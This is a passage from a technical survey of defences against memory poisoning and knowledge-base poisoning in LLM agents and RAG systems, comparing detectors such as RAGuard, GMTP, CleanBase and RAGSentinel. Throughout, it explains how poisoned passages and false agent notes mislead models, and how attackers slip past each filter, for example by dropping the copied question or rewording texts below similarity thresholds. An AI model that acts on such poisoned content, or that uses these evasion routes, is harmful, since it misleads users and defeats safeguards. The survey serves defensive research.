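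OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes memory and context poisoning in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications under the code ASI06. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry describes the central problem as an agent that carries untrusted input forward. *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes OWASP's tool for this risk, which screens everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory and uses SHA-256 hashes to detect changes made from outside. Those hashes would not help in the refund example, because the agent wrote the note itself.

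Signing memories has the same limit. In *SMSR* (2026), a server computes a tag for each memory with a secret key K:

tag = HMAC(K, content ‖ session ID ‖ time)

The agent can retrieve only memories with valid tags, which keeps out entries from anyone without the key. But when the agent saves a false note through the normal route, the server tags it like any other.

An agent can also be an unreliable signer when no one has attacked it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites research in which agents recorded permissions that nobody had given them, even in ordinary use. It also cites other research which found that a system condensing its memories could keep a claim but lose the limits on who was allowed to act on it.

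RAGShield's rule that a mixture is only as trusted as its least trusted part would help if the system always knew where each part came from. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) studies three ways to hide an untrusted origin. The agent can summarize a page in its own words, so the note appears to be the agent's. A trusted tool can repeat text from the page. Or an attacker can plant the same claim in several places, so it seems well supported. Louck gives a computer-checked proof that no defence can reliably stop these methods if it judges a memory only by its content or by the recorded steps that produced it.

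Louck's solution is to fix a memory's authority when the agent first writes it, according to where the information came from.

| Origin | What the memory can do |
|---|---|
| Untrusted source | Cannot authorize anything |
| The agent itself | Can inform the agent but not authorize an action |
| The user or a trusted tool | Can authorize an action |

Independent confirmation can raise this authority, but later summaries and repeated claims from untrusted sources cannot. According to Karunanidhi, Louck reports no successful attacks and no loss of legitimate function. The method depends on recording the origin correctly at the start, and it would give full authority to a false claim that the user sincerely repeated.

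Judging trust from the wording as well can make things worse. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) finds that a false statement can get a high trust score because it sounds confident. It solves this by using the lower of two scores, one for the content and one for the source, so that confident wording can't make up for a poor source.

Some memories are claims about the agent's own actions, such as "I have already validated this source". Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, check these against a separate log that only the program that carries out the actions can write to. If the log has no matching entry, the agent has to perform the step. Reworded false notes made GPT-4o skip a safety step in 295 of 300 trials without a defence, and in none with the log. The models in these tests are old, but the check does not depend on the model's judgement. It works only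 for actions that the log covers, and cannot verify claims about the outside world.

For such facts, the agent can check an authoritative document. Under Louck's rules, the note about the $520 limit would still be labeled as coming from the web page, and the agent could not approve a refund based on it. It would have to retrieve the company's signed policy, which sets the limit at $250.

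## Scoring one document at a time

A web page that an agent opens for the first time has no signature to check, and a signed document can still be false. In both cases the system can examine the text and give it an anomaly score. The score can measure how rare the document is compared with the rest of the corpus, how closely it resembles known attacks, or how much harm it would do if the model relied on it. The company in the refund example cares about harm, but harm depends on facts outside the document, so most published scores measure rarity or resemblance and treat them as signs of harm. These scores can flag harmless documents and miss harmful ones.

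| Document | Rare | Resembles known attacks | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine notice about refunds in Faroese krónur | Yes | No | No |
| Staff training page that quotes a typical injected instruction | No | Yes | No |
| Refund policy with $250 changed to $520 | No | No | Yes |

Rarity also depends on the corpus. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes two simple ways to measure it:

- vector rarity = 1 − cosine similarity between the document's vector and the average vector of the corpus
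- word rarity = the average, over the document's words, of log(number of documents ÷ number of documents that contain the word)

In a corpus of 10,000 documents, a word that appears in 10 of them scores 6.9 and a word that appears in half of them scores 0.7. Words such as "bypass", "injection" and "exfiltration" are rare in a general corpus but common in a security company's, so the same planted text could stand out only in the general corpus.

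### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. (Real models work with tokens, which may be parts of words.) For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

If the four words of "Refunds take five days" have probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, their product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0001, which is 10. On average, each word is as hard to predict as a random choice from ten equally likely words.

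If a meaningless string with a probability of 0.00005 replaces "days", the perplexity rises to 100. But if an attacker changes "five" to "nine", which has a probability of 0.1, it rises only to 11.9.

Perplexity works best against poison made with HotFlip, a method that swaps words one at a time to bring a document closer to a question. The result is often gibberish. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* that begins "dade approved sweaters none cheerleading champaign". They computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and removed texts that scored above 200. With the DPR retriever, this filter removed at least 99.6% of the retrieved poison from two HotFlip attacks on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions and passages. A third attack, AdvDecoding, uses a language model to choose more readable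 words. The same filter removed only 21% to 62% of its retrieved poison, and as little as 2% with another retriever.

Fluent false statements are even harder to detect. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zou and colleagues tried perplexity on PoisonedRAG's passages and found an AUROC of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO, both worse than guessing. GPT-4 wrote the false passages, and its prose is probably more predictable than much of what people write.

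Even gibberish can go undetected in a long document, because perplexity is an average. If 30 words with a perplexity of 1,000 come before 270 words with a perplexity of 30, the whole text has a perplexity of 43.

### RAGuard

RAGuard, by Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, reduces this problem by scoring the two halves of a text separately. (Two other works also use the name, a fact-checking benchmark and a different defence, as Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, point out.) For each question, the system retrieves 15 texts instead of five, so that planted texts are less likely to crowd out genuine ones. It then computes three numbers for each text, where *f* is the logarithm of perplexity:

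- difference = *f*(first half) − *f*(second half)
- maximum = the larger of *f*(first half) and *f*(second half)
- similarity = how close the text's vector is to the question's

A text that starts with gibberish and continues in normal prose has a large difference in score between its halves. If both halves are gibberish, the difference may be small, but the maximum is high. The similarity test is for texts that imitate the question too closely.

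To set the thresholds, RAGuard computes the same numbers for 1,000 random texts from the corpus. It removes a retrieved text if its difference is among the lowest or highest 2.5% of that sample, or if its maximum or similarity is among the highest 2.5%. Together, these rules could remove up to 10% of harmless texts.

The similarity rule cannot work exactly as Cheng and colleagues describe it. The 15 retrieved texts are the closest matches among millions, so nearly all of them would be in the top 2.5% of a random sample, and RAGuard would remove them. The published false-positive rates are far lower than this rule would produce, so the program presumably makes a different comparison.

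Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard on PoisonedRAG with an attacker who knows the retriever's parameters. GPT-2 supplied the perplexities.

| Corpus | RAGuard: false-positive rate | RAGuard: miss rate | Whole-text perplexity: false-positive rate | Whole-text perplexity: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.8% | 3.8% | 69.7% | 40.7% |
| MS MARCO | 3.9% | 7.6% | 39.6% | 41.6% |
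| HotpotQA | 9.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 58.7% |

After filtering, GPT-3.5 answered 97% to almost 100% of the targeted questions correctly.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee, which multiplies the miss rates of the three tests. If each test missed half the poisoned documents, the combination would miss at most 12.5%. But this holds only if the tests fail independently, and a fluent false statement passes both perplexity tests because it is fluent. That leaves only the similarity test, which helps if the attacker copied the question into the passage. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's passages, the miss rate of their version of RAGuard rose from 19% to 76%.

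### GMTP

Kim and colleagues' own method looks only at the words that helped a document get retrieved. GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) works as follows:

1. It calculates how strongly each word affects the document's similarity to the question. This is the length of the gradient, *g* = ‖∇ similarity(question, document)‖, taken with respect to the word's own vector.
2. It keeps up to ten words with the highest values.
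3. It hides each of these words in turn and uses BERT, a model trained to fill gaps in text, to estimate the probability of the original word.
4. It averages the five lowest probabilities and removes the document if the average is below a threshold.

A low value is suspicious here, unlike with the other scores. The intuition is that an attacker chose these words to get the document retrieved, so they fit badly into their sentences. The threshold is a tenth of the average for 1,000 relevant, clean documents. On Natural Questions that average was 22.5%, giving a threshold of 2.25%. The poisoned documents in the test averaged 0.02%.

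With DPR, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the retrieved documents poisoned by the PoisonedRAG, AdvDecoding and Phantom attacks on all three corpora. Its false-positive rate was about 5% or lower. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 80% to 3.5% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023.

The false alarms may matter more than one would expect from a 5% rate. On MS MARCO, with the Contriever retriever and no attack, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by a quarter, from 0.515 to 0.386. Relevant documents can contain rare but important words, such as product names, that BERT also predicts poorly.

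Kim and colleagues did not test GMTP on false information written naturally, and they acknowledge that it may not detect it. They argue that such an attacker can't be sure of getting the document retrieved. That argument is only partly reassuring, because PoisonedRAG's false passages often succeeded without a copied question or optimized words. In Kim and colleagues' closest test, the attacker optimized one word instead of 30. The retriever then returned 282 of the 1,000 poisoned documents on Natural Questions, down from 773, but GMTP removed only half of the 282.

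### DRS

The embedding vector itself can also reveal an unusual document. Clean documents vary a lot along some directions in the vector space and hardly at all along others, so a small displacement in a narrow direction may be suspicious. The basic calculation for one direction is

relative shift = distance from the clean average ÷ standard deviation of clean documents

Suppose clean documents have a standard deviation of 0.2 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A document 0.05 from the average along both has a relative shift of 0.25 along the first direction and 5 along the second.

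An earlier detector, in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024), compared each document with clean documents for the questions the company wanted to protect. It used the Mahalanobis distance, which combines the shifts in all directions. DRS (directional relative shift), which Xian and colleagues proposed in an unpublished 2025 paper, focuses on the directions with little variation.

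According to Kumar and Sahaym, Xian and colleagues tested DRS on poisoned medical questions and on attacks against agents. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the same clean documents they used to fit the score. The 1% false-positive rate is therefore a target, and new documents could produce more false alarms. In Kumar and Sahaym's medical test, DRS flagged 3.5% of harmless documents and missed 70% of poisoned documents.

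Fitting the score also takes a large sample of clean documents. Kumar and Sahaym first used 199 documents, each represented by a vector of 384 numbers, and DRS flagged 94.5% of harmless medical documents. A sample with fewer documents than dimensions has no variation in some directions, so almost any new document looks extreme in those directions. The rate fell to 3.5% after they used a larger sample and set the threshold on separate documents.

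DRS does not depend on how well a text reads, so fluent prose alone does not hide a document from it. But a false statement about an ordinary subject may have an ordinary vector. Patil's altered tax deduction barely moved the passage's vector, so DRS could detect it only if the change fell mostly in the narrow directions.

### FilterRAG

A planted document often repeats the question and states the false answer in very few words. FilterRAG, by Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measures this concentration. A small language model first answers the question from one retrieved document alone. FilterRAG then counts how often words similar to those in the question or answer occur in the document:

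frequency density = occurrences of matching words ÷ number of different words in the document

By default, it removes documents with a density of 0.2 or more.

FilterRAG's density score is high for short texts that closely fit the question, whether or not they are true. Suppose a customer asks "What is the refund limit?", the system retrieves the false text "The refund limit is $520", and the small model answers "$520". All five words in the text match the question or the answer, so the density is 5 ÷ 5 = 1, and FilterRAG removes it. The true text, "The refund limit is $250", would also score 1 and be removed. If the attacker puts the false limit in a longer text with 80 different words, 12 of which match once each, the density is 0.15 and the text passes.

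Edemacu and colleagues tested FilterRAG against PoisonedRAG on the same three corpora, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 as the answering models. They report performance close to that of the original RAG systems, but no false-positive rate. The result depends on how similar two words must be to count as a match. With GPT-4 on MS MARCO, attack success was high when only identical words counted, and it fell as the required similarity dropped from 0.9 to 0.6. Below 0.6, accuracy began to fall as well.

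### Detectors trained on examples

Choosing a density threshold is difficult, so Edemacu and colleagues also built ML-FilterRAG, a filter trained on labelled examples. It combines the density with perplexity, the number of matching words and the probability of the small model's answer. They used GPT-4o to write extra poisoned texts for training, in the style of the originals and about the same targeted questions. The test therefore shows that ML-FilterRAG can detect further examples of the same attack, but not how well it would detect a new one.

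*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-RAG, a newer trained detector built on a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each retrieved chunk to improve the ranking. CEG-RAG uses the reranker's internal activations to detect whether the retrieved text contains poison and to find the suspicious chunks. This could pick up patterns that word counts miss, but it still relies on learned signs of poisoning rather than independent knowledge of the facts.

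Other detectors look for injected instructions. Meta trained PromptGuard, a small classifier, on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each text a probability of being an attack, which serves as the anomaly score.

DataSentinel tests a document by giving it to a language model after an instruction to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, an instruction in the document has probably distracted it. This model is separate from the one that answers the user, and DataSentinel trains it to be easy to distract so that it reacts even to subtle instructions.

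Neither method has much to detect in "The refund limit is $520", because the sentence contains no command. A genuine policy, however, may tell staff "Do not approve refunds over $250 without a manager", so instruction detectors have to distinguish commands aimed at the AI system from the many instructions in ordinary documents.

### Combining scores

Each score misses some attacks, so a system can combine several. TriShieldRAG, by Mohanty and colleagues, uses a simple rule with three components, each between 0 and 1.

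The repetition score *p* is

*p* = 0.6 × (1 − share of different words) + 2 × (share of the most frequent word − 0.12)

The rule treats a negative last bracket as zero and caps *p* at 1. It measures only repetition and uses no language model, although Mohanty and colleagues call it a perplexity detector.

The pattern score *a* adds points for three warning signs, up to a maximum of 1:

| Warning sign | Points |
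|---|---|
| A document under 400 characters contains a short, question-like sentence | 0.4 |
| The document contains the exact targeted question | 0.5 |
| The document contains a stock phrase such as "verified records" | 0.3 |

The outlier score *o* is the vector rarity described earlier, 1 minus the cosine similarity to the corpus average. The combined score is the largest of three values:

score = max(*p*, *a*, 0.7*o* + 0.3 × max(*p*, *a*))

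TriShieldRAG blocks a document if the result is 0.5 or more.

Suppose a third of the words in a document are repeats, with no word making up more than 12% of the text. This gives *p* = 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2. One stock phrase gives *a* = 0.3, and the document's vector gives *o* = 0.7. The last value in the rule is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

This is larger than 0.2 and 0.3, so the score is 0.58 and TriShieldRAG blocks the document.

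The unusual vector contributes most of this, but on its own it would give 0.49, just below the threshold. If the system has no vectors, it sets *o* to zero, and the same document scores 0.3 and passes.

The rule can also block useful pages. A short, genuine FAQ entry that reads "What is the refund limit? $250" gets 0.4 for containing a question and another 0.5 if that exact question is on the list of targeted questions. The tests used the questions the attack was known to target, but a company would have to guess them, for example from a log of past questions.

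Mohanty and colleagues tested TriShieldRAG on the full Natural Questions corpus with the attack texts from PoisonedRAG. Attack success fell from 79% to 1%, but that result is for the whole pipeline, which computes the combined score, then ranks documents by trust and takes a vote among Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2. The trust ranking had an unrealistic advantage because the planted documents carried a source label that marked them as poisoned.

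The attacker then left out the copied question and gave each document a plausible title, without changing the false passage. Mohanty and colleagues report that the score fell from 0.500 to 0.000 and that all 500 documents they tested passed. (By the published formula, only a text with no repeated words could have a total of exactly zero, so the 0.000 probably refers to the pattern score.) The copied question is worth exactly 0.5 points, so the original score had come entirely from this one warning sign. With the score bypassed, attacks succeeded 62% of the time against the full pipeline, compared with 56% against a system with no defence.

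Real attackers have little reason to keep the copied question. Kumar and Sahaym cite three 2026 attacks, CamoDocs, RefineRAG and InceptionRAG, whose developers left it out because filters can detect it.

### Where each score can run

A score that depends on the user's question cannot be computed when a document first enters the corpus, because nobody has asked the question yet. Some scores also require clean documents for comparison, or access to the retriever, which a company using a closed embedding service may not have.

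| Score | Needs the question | Access to the retriever | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | None | Useful for setting the threshold |
| RAGuard | Yes | Embedding vectors | A random sample of the corpus, mostly clean |
| GMTP | Yes | Internal parameters, to compute gradients | Yes, preferably relevant ones |
| DRS | No | Embedding vectors | Yes, more than the vector has dimensions |
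| FilterRAG | Yes | None | Useful for setting the threshold |
| PromptGuard and DataSentinel | No | None | For training |
| TriShieldRAG's combined score | A list of likely questions | Embedding vectors, optional | A mostly clean corpus, for the average vector |

Kumar and Sahaym found that, on an ordinary desktop processor, perplexity and RAGuard each took about half a second per question. DRS, which reuses vectors that the system has already computed, took less than half a millisecond.

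Most of the evidence comes from question answering over a fixed corpus. DRS is the only statistical score for which Kumar and Sahaym's survey lists tests on agents. An agent that reads live pages, emails and program output often has no comparable clean collection, and it may be working on a long task with many searches instead of a single question. Program logs and code also contain many strings that are hard to predict, so a perplexity threshold set on Wikipedia could flag them constantly. Instruction detectors are easier to use with agents because they can examine any text as it arrives, but they would not stop an agent from believing a web page that gives the refund limit as $520.

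## Scoring documents against each other

A system can look for two kinds of attack by comparing documents with each other. In the first, PoisonedRAG plants five passages for a question. Each may pass a filter that reads it alone, but together they stand out because all five begin with that question and give the same false answer. In the second, an attacker plants a single document whose vector is close to those of many unrelated questions.

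*GuardRAG* (2026) examines 900 cases from three published attacks and three question sets. In 896 cases, the poisoned documents were closer to each other than to the genuine ones. In 862, a clustering program put all the poisoned documents in one group.

A system can compare documents across the whole corpus or only among the few it retrieves for a question. A corpus scan runs before users ask questions, so it doesn't slow down answers, but it must run again as documents arrive. A check at retrieval usually has only five to twenty documents to compare, but it also works on web pages outside the corpus. Neither method helps when an agent opens a single email, because there is nothing to compare it with.

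### CleanBase: groups of near-copies

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, scan a corpus for groups of unusually similar documents. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute an embedding vector for every document and link each document to the ten most similar ones.
2. Take a random half of the links and compute their mean similarity μ and standard deviation σ. Then keep only the links in the corpus with a similarity above μ + 2.5σ.
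3. Flag every group of three or more documents in which each is linked to all the others.

Suppose the links in a company's corpus have a mean similarity of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The threshold is then 0.60 + 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.85. Six of the documents concern refunds: the genuine $250 policy, an FAQ page, the gift-card rule, and three planted pages that give the limit as $520. They form 15 pairs, of which these are the most similar:

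| Pair | Similarity | Link kept |
|---|---|---|
| Planted page 1 and planted page 2 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Planted page 1 and planted page 3 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Planted page 2 and planted page 3 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Policy and FAQ page | 0.87 | Yes |
| Policy and planted page 1 | 0.82 | No |
| Policy and gift-card rule | 0.74 | No |

The three planted pages are all linked to each other, so CleanBase flags them. The policy and the FAQ page are still linked, but a group of two is too small to flag, so both pass.

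If the attacker rewords the third page until its similarity to the second falls from 0.88 to 0.84, that link disappears and all three planted pages pass. An attacker could also plant two near-copies of the genuine policy, and CleanBase would then group all three and flag the real policy too. Legitimate near-copies cause the same problem. The warranties for three washing machine models may differ in only a few figures, and deleting all three would remove the only source for each of those figures.

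Jin and colleagues derive upper limits for both error rates. The limit for the miss rate depends on the cube of the share of poisoned pairs above the threshold, because all three pairs in a group of three must be above it. If 90% of the pairs are above it, 0.9³ is about 73%, so the limit is about 27%. The real rate can be much lower when the attacker plants five documents, because each one belongs to six possible groups of three.

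CleanBase was compared with PromptGuard and DataSentinel, the two instruction detectors described earlier, on six corpora ranging from about 5,000 to 5.4 million documents. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG uses the copied question, and the white-box version uses optimized wording instead. The table gives averages over the six corpora.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Miss rate: simple injected instruction | Miss rate: black-box PoisonedRAG | Miss rate: white-box PoisonedRAG |
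|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanBase | 1.9% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 34.2% |
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 44.8% |
| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 69.8% | 98.4% | 97.2% |

PromptGuard flags more than a quarter of harmless documents, which makes it unusable for cleaning a large corpus. DataSentinel rarely flags harmless documents but misses almost all PoisonedRAG documents, because they contain no instruction for it to detect. CleanBase does worse on the white-box version of PoisonedRAG because that attack optimizes each document separately, which leaves the texts less alike. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 72.6% of the white-box documents.

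A false-positive rate of 1.9% means tens of thousands of false alarms in a corpus of millions. Jin and colleagues argue that deleting these documents does little harm because others contain the same facts. They wrote questions about wrongly flagged documents, and the system found the right document for 94% of the questions before CleanBase's clean-up and 85% after it. But they drew the documents from the false alarms of all three detectors, and most were evidently PromptGuard's. The system cannot retrieve a document that CleanBase has deleted, so the 85% covers only documents that CleanBase kept.

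The embedding model matters even more. With Contriever-msmarco, which the test system also used for retrieval, CleanBase missed 9.6% of black-box PoisonedRAG documents on Natural Questions. It missed 41.6% with the original Contriever and 92.6% with ANCE. A company should therefore plant test documents in a copy of its corpus before it relies on such a scan.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) uses a simpler rule. It divides the corpus into clusters and removes any document whose similarity to the centre of its cluster is above a fixed threshold. This also catches tight groups of planted texts. But in a cluster with no planted texts, the documents nearest the centre may be the most typical ones on their subject, and the rule would remove those first.

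### Documents that turn up everywhere

CleanBase cannot flag a lone document that appears in the results for many questions. Researchers call such a document a hub, and the vectors planted in the empty middle of a corpus, described earlier, are examples. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on image search in which one planted item, optimized for 100 captions, ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions.

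A detector released by Cisco runs 10,000 sample searches, half using the vectors of random documents and half using the centres of clusters. It counts how often each document appears in the top 20 results, giving more weight to higher ranks, and measures how unusual each count is.

The mean and standard deviation are poor measures for this, because a hub inflates both. Suppose five documents appear in 10, 20, 20, 30 and 3,000 searches. The mean is 616 and the standard deviation about 1,192, so the hub is only two standard deviations above the mean. The detector uses medians instead:

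score = (count − median count) ÷ median distance from the median count

The median count is 20. The distances from it are 10, 0, 0, 10 and 2,980, and their median is 10. The hub's score is therefore (3,000 − 20) ÷ 10 = 298.

A second measure, cluster spread, reflects whether a document appears for unrelated subjects. The detector sorts the sample searches into *n* groups by meaning and computes

spread = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ) ÷ log *n*

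where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the shares of the document's appearances that come from each group. If they come equally from all groups, the spread is 1, and if they all come from one group, it is 0. Planted hubs aimed at all subjects had a spread of 0.92, but hubs aimed at one subject had only 0.06.

In each of two image collections with about 5,000 items, the detector ranked nine of ten planted hubs in its top ten and all ten in its top 20. Hubs aimed at one subject were harder to find. When Habler and colleagues added 15 harmless general hubs, these took all of the top ten places, even though the AUROC was 0.995. A new scan using only searches on the targeted subject found all ten planted hubs. A company would have to scan each important subject separately.

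Habler and colleagues also scanned a million ordinary passages from MS MARCO. None had a combined score above 10, while the planted hubs in their other tests scored 13 to 17. The gap is encouraging, but those hubs were in collections of about 5,000 items, so the scores may not be comparable. The detector would probably miss PoisonedRAG's texts, because each is close to only one question and would rarely appear in the sample searches.

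### Clustering the retrieved documents

*TrustRAG* (2025) uses *k*-means clustering to sort the documents retrieved for a question into two groups. The algorithm places two centres among the documents' embedding vectors, assigns each document to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. TrustRAG treats an unusually dense group as suspicious. A single planted document cannot form a dense group, so TrustRAG then also compares the documents with what the language model learned in training.

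*K*-means always produces two groups, even when every document is genuine, so the difficulty is deciding which group, if any, to remove. RAGDefender, by Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, bases this decision on shared words. For questions that one passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. It splits the retrieved documents into two groups by similarity.
2. It finds the five most important words across all of them and counts the documents that contain at least three.
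3. If more than half of the documents do, it assumes that the larger group is poisoned. Otherwise, it assumes that the smaller one is. The size of that group is its estimate *N* of the number of poisoned documents.
4. It takes the *N*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2 most similar pairs and adds up each document's squared similarities in those pairs. It then removes the *N* documents with the highest totals.

The last step corrects some mistakes in the grouping because it uses only the estimate of *N*, not the groups themselves. For questions that require several sources, RAGDefender instead estimates *N* by counting the documents that are more similar to the rest than is typical for the set.

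This design can work even when most of the retrieved passages are poisoned, as long as at least one is genuine. On Natural Questions, with four poisoned passages for each genuine one, it cut the success rate of attacks against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. The check took less than a second and needed no graphics processor. It did much worse in BlendedRAG, one of three other RAG designs that Kim, Lee and Koo tested, where attacks still succeeded 62% of the time on average.

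Under these rules, though, RAGDefender always removes at least one passage, because the smaller group is never empty. Suppose the system retrieves five genuine passages about refunds, and most contain three of the five important words. RAGDefender then treats the larger group as poisoned and removes three or four of the five passages. The tests on Natural Questions were unlikely to reveal this, because each question came with one passage that answered it and four that were only loosely related.

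### AV Filter: passages that dominate the answer

A poisoned passage that determines the answer despite nine genuine ones must have an unusually strong influence on it. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, estimate this influence from attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes as a language model writes the next one. Their AV Filter calculates each passage's percentage share of the total attention from the answer to the passages. If the variance of the shares is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and recalculates. It stops when the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as the operator allows.

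Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at 26.2, the mean for clean retrievals plus one standard deviation. The following examples use ten passages, so each would receive 10% of the attention if it were divided equally.

| Shares of attention | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One poisoned passage with 37%, nine genuine ones with 7% each | (27² + 9 × 3²) ÷ 10 = 81 | The filter removes the poisoned passage |
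| Five poisoned passages with 14% each, five genuine ones with 6% each | (5 × 4² + 5 × 4²) ÷ 10 = 16 | The filter removes nothing |

In the second case the poisoned passages together receive 70% of the attention, but no single one stands out. A genuine passage can also stand out if it is the only one with the answer, so Choudhary and colleagues assume that at least two genuine passages support the answer. If only the signed policy gives the refund limit, the AV Filter may remove the policy.

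The tests suited the filter perfectly, because the attacker poisoned one of ten passages and the filter could remove only one. With the filter, average attack success was about 5% to 7% on three question sets, and accuracy without an attack fell by about 4 to 6 percentage points. For GPT-4o, whose attention weights are not public, Choudhary and colleagues used the smaller open model Mistral-7B as a stand-in. Adaptive attackers who optimized their passages to spread the attention succeeded in up to 35% of cases. They needed full access to the model and the genuine passages, and up to 10,000 seconds of computation per question.

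### RAGSentinel: distance from the majority

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for documents that disagree with the rest. A separate encoder model processes the question alone and then with each document. The difference between the encoder's internal numbers with and without a document measures that document's effect. RAGSentinel limits unusually large differences and subtracts their average, which removes the effect of the common topic. It then finds the geometric median of the results, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Documents whose results point away from this median, or from their nearest neighbours, get high anomaly scores. RAGSentinel keeps at most half of the documents, rounded up, starting with the lowest scores.

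On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If three genuine documents are at 1, 2 and 3 and two poisoned ones are at 100, the mean is 41.2 but the median is 3. When poisoned documents are the majority, with three at 100 and two genuine ones at 1 and 2, the median is 100 and the genuine documents become the outliers.

Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel keeps only genuine documents under three main conditions:

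- Fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned.
- The results for the genuine documents are close together and point in nearly the same direction.
- The result for every poisoned document points in a clearly different direction from that of every genuine one.

They don't claim that every false document meets the last condition, and a company cannot check it without already knowing which documents are poisoned.

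The formulas also make the second condition very strict. After RAGSentinel subtracts the average, the results for all the documents add up to zero. With one poisoned document in ten, the average of the nine genuine results is therefore one ninth as long as the poisoned result and points the opposite way. The proof requires this genuine average to be longer than

*k* ÷ (*k* − 2*k*′) × the largest distance between two genuine results

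where *k* is the number of documents and *k*′ the number of poisoned ones. Here the factor is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. The poisoned result must therefore be more than 9 × 1.25 = 11.25 times as long as the largest distance between two genuine results. Few real retrievals are likely to meet this condition, so the tests are better evidence than the guarantee.

With one poisoned document in ten, PoisonedRAG succeeded in 3% to 11% of cases across three question sets and three small language models. With four or more, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one. Even without an attack, the filter reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MS MARCO from 86% to 72%. Three adaptive attacks raised the success rate only slightly, but those attackers could not run the encoder. The default encoder is BGE-M3, which anyone can download, so an attacker who guesses which encoder the company uses may be able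 to run it.

### When poison is the majority

These methods make different assumptions about what poison looks like, and some of them conflict.

| Method | What it treats as suspicious | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CleanBase | Three or more near-copies in the corpus | The attacker plants at least three similar documents |
| Hubness detector | Documents that appear for unusually many questions | Hubs are rare in the corpus |
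| TrustRAG's and RAGDefender's clustering | The most tightly grouped retrieved documents | Genuine documents differ more from each other than poisoned ones do |
| AV Filter | Passages with much more attention than the rest | Poison is a minority, and at least two genuine passages give the answer |
| RAGSentinel | Documents far from the majority | Most retrieved documents are genuine and agree |

RAGDefender may remove several genuine passages that agree on the $250 limit, while RAGSentinel may keep several planted ones that agree on $520.

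PoisonedRAG's 500 poisoned texts made up about 0.02% of the corpus built from Wikipedia, but nearly everything the system retrieved for the targeted questions. It is therefore much safer for corpus scans to assume that poison is rare than for checks at retrieval. The hubness detector's AUROC averaged 1.00 across five corpora when hubs made up 2% or less of the documents, but fell to 0.92 at 10% and 0.82 at 30% because the hubs changed what counted as normal. CleanBase has a similar built-in limit, because at most 1 ÷ (1 + 2.5²), or about 14%, of a set of links can be 2.5 standard deviations or more above the set's mean, whatever the similarities are. But an attacker would need a huge number of documents to reach either limit.

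Choudhary and colleagues think poisoning a majority is impractical at retrieval too, because an attacker would have to get many pages into the top results and keep them there. This is plausible for a popular subject on Google Search, but less so for an obscure one or a small company's corpus. Retrieving more documents helps if the attacker has planted only a few. With one poisoned document, the attack success rate against RAGSentinel on Natural Questions fell from 5% with eight retrieved documents to 1% with sixteen.

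Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested two simple anomaly scores on 100 HotpotQA questions, with five retrieved passages each. One measures the gap between the passages' retrieval scores, and the other their spread. Both work when a single planted passage matches the question much better than the four genuine ones do. When all five passages are planted, they all match it well, and the gap disappears.

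| | One planted passage per question | Five planted passages per question |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of each score | 0.999 | 0.46 |
| Answers containing the attacker's answer, without a defence | 60 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| How many of those each score intercepted | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |

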